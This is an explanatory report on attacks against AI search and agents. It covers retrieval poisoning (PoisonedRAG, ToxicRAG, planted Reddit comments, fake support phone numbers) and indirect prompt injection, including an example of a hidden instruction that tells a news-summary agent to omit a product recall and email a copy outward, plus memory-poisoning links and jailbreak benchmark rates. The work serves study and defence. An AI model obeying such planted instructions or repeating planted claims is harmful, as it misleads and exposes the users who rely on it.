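BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a simpler test with a sillier claim after hearing from a search specialist that people were manipulating chatbots with ordinary blog posts. He wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", put himself first and said the ranking came from a championship in South Dakota, which he had invented. The other contestants were either fictional or real people who had agreed to appear.

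Germain's page took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating its claim that Germain was a hot dog eating champion, while Anthropic's Claude did not. No developer trains and releases a new model in a day, so the claim must have reached them through live search. The route is much clearer here than in the bixonimania experiment. Germain's test also needed no preprint server or fake university.

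It did need a subject with little or no existing coverage. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate. Germain used another such subject for a page about traffic police who were good with hula hoops. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for the officers during the conversation, and Google's AI summary described two of the invented officers.

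Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page claiming victory in a later contest, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this to his claim appearing on more pages by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the story while saying it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make AI tools more likely to repeat it, at least when a system counts mentions without accounting for what they say about the claim. One failed attempt is weak evidence for this, and the corrected answers about bixonimania suggest the opposite.

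Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Businesses have more to gain from exploiting it than he did. He found that AI tools had based claims about a medical product on a company's fake study. He also cited research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 percent of cases, used a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

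## Planted documents in AI search and retrieval

Thomas Germain's hot-dog page reached chatbots because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. Attacks are harder when the system's documents already contain the right answer, but researchers have made them work in the laboratory since 2024, with success rates above 90 percent in collections of millions of passages. In simulated attacks on agents that search the web, planted names appeared in about 10 to 51 percent of the agents' reports, and even those rates depend on conditions that a real attacker may not have. Fraudsters have nevertheless placed false customer-service phone numbers in AI search answers.

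### How a retriever picks its passages

The retriever is the part of a RAG system that picks passages for the model. It compares the question's embedding, a list of numbers, with the embedding of each passage. A common measure of their similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. The question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" might become (0.8, 0.6), a passage about OpenAI's leadership (0.9, 0.4), and a passage about Apple's leadership (0.3, 0.9). The OpenAI passage scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, and the Apple passage scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78, so the retriever ranks the OpenAI passage higher. The retriever scores every passage in the collection this way and gives the model the few that score highest, often five.

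The score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. If someone replaced "Sam Altman" with "Tim Cook" in the OpenAI passage, its numbers would hardly change. The size of the collection also offers little protection, because even among millions of passages, a planted text competes only with the few on the same subject.

### The two conditions of PoisonedRAG

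Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) started this line of research with the attack in *PoisonedRAG*, which first circulated in 2024. They reasoned that a planted text must rank among the retriever's top passages for the chosen question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question scores very high but contains no answer, while a persuasive false story may use different words from the question and rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. They had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the false answer, checked that a model reading them would give that answer, and tried again if it didn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average. Then they pasted the question in front of this passage. An attacker can do this without access to the retriever or the model under attack.

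The researchers tested the attack on three collections, planting five texts for each of 100 questions. The retriever passed five passages to the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97 percent of questions in a collection of 2.7 million passages, 99 percent in one of 5.2 million and 91 percent in one of 8.8 million. Without the planted texts, the same system answered 70 to 83 percent of the questions correctly. Across eight models, the attack's success rates ranged from 88 to 99 percent.

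The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any response that contained the false answer, even one that mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers read GPT-4's responses themselves, the measured success rate in the smallest collection fell from 97 to 92 percent.

The comparisons show that both conditions matter. In the smallest collection, planting only the question got the text retrieved every time but produced the false answer in 3 percent of cases. Planting only the false story filled about half of the top five results and produced the false answer in 69 percent of cases. But in the 5.2-million-passage collection, the story alone produced the false answer every time. An ordinary false article can therefore be enough if it uses the same words as the question.

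An example with five retrieved passages shows why the rates are so high. Suppose the best genuine passages for the OpenAI question score 0.84, 0.79, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.62, and only the top two name Sam Altman. An attacker adds five passages naming Tim Cook. Each begins with the question, so they score between 0.90 and 0.95 and push every genuine passage out of the top five. The model then receives five passages naming Cook and none naming Altman, so it has no conflicting evidence to weigh.

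If the attacker adds only one passage, the model receives one passage supporting Cook, two supporting Altman and two that name neither, so it has a reasonable chance of answering correctly. In the actual test on the smallest collection, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted, so most of the 97 percent success rate came from displacing passages with the correct answer.

### One text instead of five

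Later attacks are designed to work with a single planted text, even when the model also receives accurate passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one such attack, CorruptRAG. Its text mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the false one as current, which can lead the model to disregard the accurate passages.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, developed this into a more detailed false story. Their software has a language model invent events that supposedly changed the facts, then up to 15 authorities that supposedly accept the change. It combines them in a paragraph of up to 220 words and revises the text if a test model doesn't accept the false claim. One example concerns the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Mr Willoughby. The planted text states that earlier cast lists named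 Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected the mistake and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

With one planted text per question, ToxicRAG succeeded in 61 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text, succeeded in 22 to 46 percent. ToxicRAG did better because its texts were more persuasive, not because they ranked higher. On one set of questions, PoisonedRAG got at least one planted text into the top five results for 88 percent of the questions but succeeded on at most 43 percent. ToxicRAG got its text into the top five for only 66 percent and succeeded on 61 to 63 percent, so its texts seem to have worked nearly every time the model saw them.

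But the collections were small. Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for one question set and 200 for another, alongside 100 planted ones. The third had 9,139 genuine passages, and ToxicRAG had its lowest rates there. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each result comes from a single run. The experiment is decent evidence that a story about changed facts works better on small models than a bare assertion, but much weaker evidence of how often such a text would surface in a collection of millions.

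### Comments on pages that agents keep finding

A deep-research agent breaks a question into parts, runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. An attacker can't predict what it will search for, and one bad page might be expected to have little effect among dozens of others.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that different searches on one topic often lead to the same few pages. This is a weakness because anyone can write on many of these pages, such as Reddit threads. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source systems, and between 17 and 23 percent of the pages retrieved were on sites where users supply the content. One system found the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

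An attacker can therefore look for a page that keeps appearing in search results and add a comment to it. The researchers simulated this without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added a recommendation for something that didn't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca, to a real page the agent had found.

The three systems handle what they find differently:

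- Co-STORM has several agents discuss the topic, with up to 1,000 words of retrieved text in each turn. Once an agent cites something, it enters a shared store from which the system writes the report.
- STORM researches the question from three perspectives, with three rounds for each, and then combines the results.
- OmniThink cuts pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and gives each section of its report the three pieces most similar to the section's subject.

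Reddit blocks the simple requests these systems send, so they normally see only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words. Adding about 13 words to the snippet of a single page got the fictional product or business into 22 to 37 percent of the reports. The rate was highest, at 51 percent, for STORM when the researchers altered the snippets of every page it found from one Reddit community or forum.

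In a second test, the systems received whole Reddit threads, up to three of which had about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of everything retrieved. When a system retrieved an altered thread, its report mentioned the fictional name in 53 percent of cases for Co-STORM, 41 percent for STORM and 30 percent for OmniThink. Across all runs, including those that never retrieved an altered thread, the rates were 19, 31 and 18 percent. These overall rates are closer to the risk for a user, while the higher ones measure how easily an agent is misled by something it reads.

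OmniThink probably did best because its filter blocked planted comments that didn't resemble the section's subject. The topic also made a difference in the snippet test, where a made-up roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of the reports whose agents had seen it, and a made-up cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible.

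This is a milder success than PoisonedRAG's. In the researchers' example, Sol Azteca appears among several real restaurants, and a reader might choose one of the others. The reports also came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. The researchers did not attack the commercial systems because that would have required putting false material on the live web.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already planting such comments. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements on Co-STORM, the most easily misled of the three systems. It recommended a non-existent compound in 10 percent of its reports. The rate was lower mainly because the questions were more varied, so the altered page came up in only 22 percent of the runs.

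### When the false evidence seems to agree

In March 2026, a television programme about consumer protection tested real chatbots by inventing a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and publishing fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, citing a report in the South China Morning Post.

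The programme varied everything at once, so it couldn't show whether the results came from the number of pages or their apparent quality. To separate the two, Bi and colleagues built a closed copy of part of the web with 72,039 real pages and added 770 false ones promoting 154 invented brands, five pages per brand. They kept the claim and the number of pages the same but varied the presentation in three versions. In the simplest, a personal or community post just makes the claim. The second places the claim in a natural-looking guide or ranking. The third adds ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback that seem to confirm it.

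Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions in these environments. They could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. The researchers recorded whether each agent saw an invented brand, provisionally accepted it, looked for independent evidence and recommended it in the end.

The agents got worse at recognising false evidence as it became more elaborate, which Bi and colleagues call the "corroboration trap". All the apparent support came from the same attacker, much as the hackers who broke into the Qatar News Agency used several of its accounts to confirm one lie. But an agent that counts a rating, a certificate and a review as three sources becomes more confident with each one.

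Agents were less likely to recommend an invented brand when they searched for themselves than when they were given all the pages at once. But they weren't consistently better at recognising false evidence, so some probably avoided the brand without realising it was fake. Telling agents to be cautious made them check more often, but those that had already accepted a brand rarely dropped it after checking, even when they had found new evidence from an independent source. Checking is therefore of little use unless agents have a rule for what to do with the result.

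### Which sources do models prefer?

ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cite Reddit more often than any other website, according to an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations that Zhang and colleagues quote. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Mochizuki and colleagues, which found that 7 to 30 percent of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited were easy for outsiders to change. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

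The search engine, rather than the model, may mostly determine how often an AI system cites Reddit. Co-STORM and STORM cited user-written sites about as often as they retrieved them. These sites supplied 16.7 percent of the pages Co-STORM retrieved and 16.9 percent of the pages it cited. For STORM, the figures were 18.7 and 18.6 percent. Only OmniThink cited such sites noticeably less often than it retrieved them.

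On the same 176 questions, user-written sites made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4 percent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's system never found these pages, ignored them, or used them without citing them. In the last case, a user would have no way to trace a planted claim.

Zhang and colleagues cite research by Aggarwal and colleagues in which authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics affected whether AI search tools used a source. All four are easy to fake, but adding more doesn't always help. When Lu and colleagues varied the number of invented authorities in their planted texts from 5 to 25, the success rate barely changed.

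### Claims an agent can check for itself

Models reject planted claims when they have better information to rely on. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that look for security flaws in software in *Poisoned Playbooks*. Such agents consult public write-ups of how other people found or exploited flaws. The researchers wrote false write-ups, each in 30 to 60 minutes, and tested them on 11 training exercises and 11 real vulnerabilities. A typical false write-up claims that a promising line of attack can't work, so an agent that believes it gives up on a real flaw.

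They sorted the results by the evidence available to the agent:

1. If the agent could test the claim against the program's own code, it often rejected it.
2. If the evidence lay in the model's general knowledge, the result depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted.
3. If the claim concerned something the agent could neither see nor already know, such as the behaviour of an outside component, both versions accepted it.

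When the researchers withheld the correct write-ups, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted the false claim in all 23 tests. This condition is extreme, but it resembles the data void in the first days after someone discovers a new vulnerability, when few reliable accounts exist and defenders need an answer before better sources appear.

These results help explain why better models alone don't solve the problem. A more capable model can refute more claims using what it learned in training, but its training data won't cover a restaurant that opened last month or a customer-service number that changed yesterday.

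### False support numbers in search answers

Fraudsters have long planted fake customer-service numbers on the web, and AI search now repeats some of them. Phone numbers suit this fraud because the digits don't show who owns them. Someone who calls what they think is an airline has little reason to doubt a polite person who claims to work there.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (September 2026) reported on a study by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz that found active campaigns imitating 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on social media and on government and university websites. Callers reached a professional-sounding call centre that offered to help but charged far more than the official fees.

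The posts contained numbers written with emojis and unusual characters. Presumably a filter that looks for ordinary digits misses these numbers, while a language model can still read them and write them normally.

Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes a similar campaign against users of Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. The fraudsters broke into parts of government and educational websites and uploaded PDFs there so that search engines would rank the PDFs highly. Some AI search features then listed the scammers' phone numbers as the ones to call to report fraud. The victims already thought somebody had stolen from them. Gizmodo also reported that the security company Aurascape had found scam numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

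Jacobs reports in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that Alex Rivlin, an estate agent in Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise and got a phone number from Google's AI Overviews. Within 24 hours, fraudulent charges appeared on Rivlin's credit card. This is stronger evidence of harm than there is for the Pravda network or bixonimania, because it connects an AI answer to a person who acted on it. But it is only one case, and the 374 brands were targets of planted posts, not necessarily brands for which an AI system gave a false number.

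The researchers in the Globes report told Google and OpenAI what they had found. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its reward programme for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", since answers vary from one query to the next. Google's reply only addresses whether it would pay for the report. OpenAI's reason is weaker, because variation makes an error harder to demonstrate, but some people will still call a false phone number if it appears in one answer out of ten.

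Even after the posts are removed, AI systems can still draw on copies held by sites such as the Internet Archive, according to Globes.

### Filters that look for suspicious text

The simplest defences flag text that seems odd. One measure is perplexity, which is how unlikely a passage is according to a language model. It can catch the jumbled words that some older attacks used, but newer attacks use language models to write fluent prose. Zhang and colleagues found that the planted text was more fluent than genuine Reddit comments, so a perplexity filter would have removed the genuine comments and kept the advertisement.

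Rewording the question before searching helps a little. The planted texts in PoisonedRAG begin with the exact question, so a paraphrase should match them less well. Rewording lowered the attack's success rates in the three collections from 97, 99 and 91 percent to 87, 93 and 79 percent. Removing identical passages made no difference, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combined several checks in a single score between 0 and 1:

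T = 0.4 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P)

F measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and C measures whether they agree with one another. P estimates how likely they are to be poisoned, based on signs such as suspicious phrases or internal contradictions. The system lowers the score further if P exceeds 0.7 and treats any answer with a final score below 0.5 as untrustworthy.

In each test, about 15 of 100 samples involved a poisoned document. The system caught all the documents with planted instructions (discussed in the next section). It caught about half of those with an added contradiction, a fifth of those with subtle distortions, and none of those where the attacker had replaced one name or number with another.

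The formula helps explain this last result. If an attacker changes 1932 to 1942 in a passage, the passage fully supports the answer 1942. F, which has the largest weight, can therefore be high for the false answer because that answer is faithful to its source. P doesn't help, because the altered sentence looks as normal as the original. To catch the change, the system would need the right date from another source.

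### Answering from each passage and then voting

Another defence changes how the model uses the passages. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages together, so one passage can include an instruction to treat the others as out of date. An isolate-then-aggregate system has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. The simplest version chooses the most common answer and ignores passages that don't provide one. Lu and colleagues describe one such system, RobustRAG, among the existing defences.

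This removes ToxicRAG's main advantage. However many archives its story invents, it gets one vote and can't change what the model makes of the other passages. The vote still fails when the planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that contain the answer, as this example with five retrieved passages shows:

| Planted | Genuine, with the answer | Genuine, without it | Vote, true to false | Result |
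|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 to 1 | True answer wins |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 to 1 | True answer wins |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 1 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | False answer wins |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 5 | False answer wins |

In the fourth row, three of the five passages are genuine, but the system still gives the false answer. This may be common, because one of the question sets that Lu and colleagues used averages little more than one passage marked as relevant per question. Other passages may also contain the answer, but for an obscure question, two planted texts could easily outnumber the genuine passages that do.

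The last row is PoisonedRAG's standard attack, against which voting doesn't help. Retrieving more passages might bring back some genuine ones. Zou and colleagues tried this without a vote. In one test with 50 passages, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41 percent of the time. A vote among those 50 would help only if more than five contained the right answer.

Voting also assumes that the passages are independent. If five clients of a news agency published the same forged dispatch, their copies would get five votes unless the system recognised their common origin and counted them once.

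Answering from each passage separately also has practical drawbacks. With five passages, the model has to produce five answers instead of one. If a question needs one fact from each of two passages, neither passage can answer it alone. A simple vote also doesn't work for a research report, because a comment recommending Sol Azteca doesn't contradict one recommending another restaurant.

### Why laboratory rates are higher than real ones

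The success rates fall as the attacker's position becomes more realistic:

| Test | What the attacker could do | What the system searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Add five texts for each known question | 2.7 to 8.8 million passages | False answer in 88–99% |
| Lu and colleagues | Add one text for each known question | 115 to 9,139 genuine passages | False answer in 61–91% |
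| Zhang and colleagues, whole threads | Add comments to up to three pages per topic | Google results | Fictional name in 18–31% of reports |
| Zhang and colleagues, supplements | Add a line to one search snippet | Google results | Fictional compound in 10% of reports |

The rows also differ in models, questions and definitions of success, so the decline has more than one cause.

An attacker's most obvious advantage is knowing the question in advance, but the exact wording seems to matter less than one might expect. Paraphrasing the question lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by only 6 to 12 percentage points. The attacker still has to guess which subject people will ask about, which is easy for "Lufthansa customer service number" but hard for most other questions.

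A bigger advantage is that Zou's and Lu's teams could put their texts straight into the collection. On the open web, an attacker has to get a page indexed and ranked, or find an existing page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues included part of this difficulty, since their comment counted only when the agent found the page. But they chose the pages using searches the same agents had made for the same questions, and no moderator could delete their comments.

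A planted document's overall success rate is the product of its success rates at each step. In the snippet test with one altered page, Co-STORM found the page in 61 percent of runs and mentioned the fictional name in 51 percent of those, or 31 percent of all runs. If moderators deleted half of the planted comments before a search engine indexed them, the overall rate would fall to about 15 percent.

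Zhang and colleagues made the attack harder than it needed to be by putting their text at the end of each thread, where a system is most likely to cut it off. A real attacker could use fake accounts to vote a comment to the top, and could post repeatedly and keep whatever works. A 1 percent success rate, though poor for a research paper, could be enough for fraudsters who publish thousands of posts a day and need only a few people to call.

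## Instructions hidden in pages that agents read

In retrieval attacks, attackers plant documents to make an AI system accept a claim as true. They can instead put an instruction on a page and hope that an AI agent will read and obey it, which is called indirect prompt injection. Surveys have found thousands of such instructions on live websites, but most look like pranks or attempts to annoy data scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. Few of them worked in a test on 13 models.

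Skilled attackers succeed more often. In benchmark results published in September 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0 percent of cases against Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5 percent against GPT-6 Astra. An automated attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against the Claude system in 38 of 40 coding scenarios.

### Why a page can give orders

A language model receives its instructions and the pages it fetches as one run of text. Markers show where each part begins, but no separate program stops a sentence in a web page from influencing what the model writes next, so developers can only train the model to give some parts more authority than others.

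Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's name into a database command, the visitor could type a command instead of a name. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because a model has to process the meaning of a page to summarise it, and it processes instructions the same way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this mixing of trusted instructions and outside data. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

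Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction on a page, because users often want an agent to follow some, such as the steps on a program's website for installing it. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that exploits this judgment. Screening is easier for the boxes that relay emergency alerts, which can at least check a code's format and date.

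Greshake and colleagues described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Chatbots had just begun to search the web and call other programs, and they argued that this let an attacker reach users remotely, without typing anything into their chatbot. They demonstrated attacks on applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### How an instruction changes a news summary

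Suppose a dairy company's press office uses an agent to monitor the news. Every morning it searches for the company's name, reads five pages and emails the office a summary. One of today's pages is a trade magazine's report that the company has recalled a cheese. Somebody has broken into the magazine's website and added two sentences, in white letters on a white background, instructing any AI assistant to leave out the recall and send a copy of its summary to an outside address.

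1. The agent's software downloads the page and strips out the formatting to save space. The white sentences now look like any other text in the article.
2. The software adds this text to the model's input, together with the press office's request and the other four pages.
3. The model writes the summary. If it treats the white sentences as part of the page, it reports the recall. If it treats them as part of its task, it leaves the recall out.
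4. The agent emails the summary to the press office. If it also follows the second sentence, it sends a copy to a stranger.

The press office gets a summary in which every statement is true. Employees may not think to check the magazine's page, but anyone who does will find an ordinary article about a recall.

Any chatbot could leave out the recall, but only an agent with permission to email strangers could send the copy.

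An attacker doesn't need to know who will read the page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward private messages. An attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

### What people have hidden on live websites

Khodayari's team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, some 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected computers, brought the total to 15,387.

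The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues found are only about one in 124,000, though they call the phenomenon widespread. An agent that read 50 random pages a day would come across such an instruction about once in seven years. The true number of pages is higher, because the search would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording or most other languages, and any that a site shows only to AI agents. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker would choose a page that the target's searches are likely to find.

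The researchers inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. Some had more than one, so the numbers in this table add up to more than 15,387:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
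| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

The most common wording, which appeared 3,504 times, tells the model to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class such disruption as offensive, but that label is debatable. Site operators apparently placed about four-fifths of all the instructions on their own sites, and the researchers think most were aimed at crawlers and scrapers. A site owner who feeds nonsense to an uninvited scraper may see this as self-defence.

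Only 220 of the instructions on Common Crawl came from site users, for example in comments. The compromised trade magazine above would be unusual, although a survey like this could easily count an intruder's addition as the site owner's own text.

The promotional instructions are closer to an influence operation. One website had 541 copies, across 540 pages, of an instruction for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other. A propaganda network could use the same method, though an instruction to distrust all other sources may also make a model less likely to rely on the page.

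About 87 percent of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. More than half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before a page and browsers don't display. Others were in metadata or in text too small or faint to see. The Internet Archive had saved some of the affected pages a year earlier, and 66 percent of those pages already contained an instruction at that time.

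Google searched Common Crawl too, using Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches, according to SecurityWeek. It mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions one instruction to "Tweet like a bird". Google also found attempts to steal passwords for software services and to delete every file on a user's computer, but thought the deletion attempt was so simple that it was unlikely to succeed. Malicious injections grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the Google post quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google gave no estimate of how common injections are, so the growth may be from a very small number.

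### Instructions for reviewers and for an assistant's memory

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers from 14 institutions had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 of their preprints. The instructions, often in white or tiny type, were to give a positive review. They could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot, and one author defended them as a way to catch reviewers who did. Khodayari's survey found 502 instructions on ordinary web pages that also called for favourable reviews.

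Marketers have tried to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different examples of this from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. The links were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message asking for a summary of the page and telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant with a memory feature might store that as the user's preference and apply it to later conversations.

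All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. They could create the buttons with free software, which its makers advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in Copilot, its own assistant. Its examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a user asks for the day's top news, and the assistant draws on a single outlet because it has stored an instruction describing that outlet as the most reliable. The user would have no reason to connect the answer with a button they had clicked weeks before.

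These links also get around a defence that works against hidden text in web pages, which is to train a model to trust its user more than a page. The links put the instruction in the user's own message box, so that training can lead the model to obey it.

### Do the ordinary instructions work?

Models seldom follow the instructions hidden in web pages. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats and read all 5,200 answers. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 answers, or 1.6 percent. Small models did so in 4.2 percent of their answers, and commercial models such as GPT in 0.6 percent.

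When the models got only the page's plain text, they followed the hidden instructions in 3.9 percent of cases overall, and the small models did so in 8 percent. With the page's full code, the overall figure fell to 1.1 percent. The code shows that a passage is hidden or sits in a comment, and converting the page to plain text, as the press office's software did in the example, removes that clue. But the full code also made many pages too long for some models, and about a fifth of those runs ended in an error, so some of the apparent resistance was a failure to produce any summary.

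In six cases, a model warned about the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

This test measures the effect of instructions already on the web, many of them crude, on models that had no tools that could do damage. It provides little evidence of how an agent would respond to an attacker who has studied it and keeps trying.

### Success rates against current models

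The company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers to turn the best attacks into a benchmark. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if the agent does something seriously harmful, such as leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment.

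Anthropic and OpenAI published results within two days of each other, on versions of the benchmark with 1,804 and 1,810 attacks. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and all the others from Anthropic's card:

| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not stated | 8.5% |
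| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not stated | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | 27.0% |

An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 5, with p = 0.004 and k = 15, this gives about 5.8 percent. The measured figure is a little lower, probably because an attack is more likely to fail in a scenario where an earlier one failed.

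An older result shows this more clearly. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of the first 25 would almost certainly succeed at that rate. The measured rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was only 78.6 percent, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

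Benchmark scores also go out of date. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on an earlier edition of the benchmark. The rate is 4.8 percent on the newer edition, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. New attacks probably explain much of the increase.

The comparison between companies is rougher than it looks in the table. Anthropic's models ran without their special protection against injections, while GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on. Attacks also tend to work best on models that the competitors could practise on, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its results.

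### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to give web pages and emails no authority of their own. OpenAI strengthens this training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which writes prompt injections that the model learns to resist while still completing its legitimate task.

In OpenAI's own tests with this kind of attacker, resistance to instructions in outside content rose from 96.23 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, but a model trained against one attacker should improve most against similar attackers.

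Another OpenAI test gave agents a browsing task in an environment that also contained a message board with improper instructions, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never followed them but still interacted with the board in 27 percent of runs.

Many products add a second model or program that inspects what an agent reads. Anthropic pairs its browser agent with classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. Its newer products also check the agent's proposed actions, so an attack has to get past both checks.

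### When the attacker adapts

Testing a defence against a fixed collection of attacks can make it look better than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. Nasr and colleagues made this point in a 2025 paper on adaptive attacks, and Anthropic cites the paper as a reason to test its models against attackers that can learn.

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade practised on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

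| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Both attackers used the same scenarios. A developer who had tested Opus 5 only against the first attacker would have concluded that it was fairly safe. The detectors stopped most of the stronger attacker's attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

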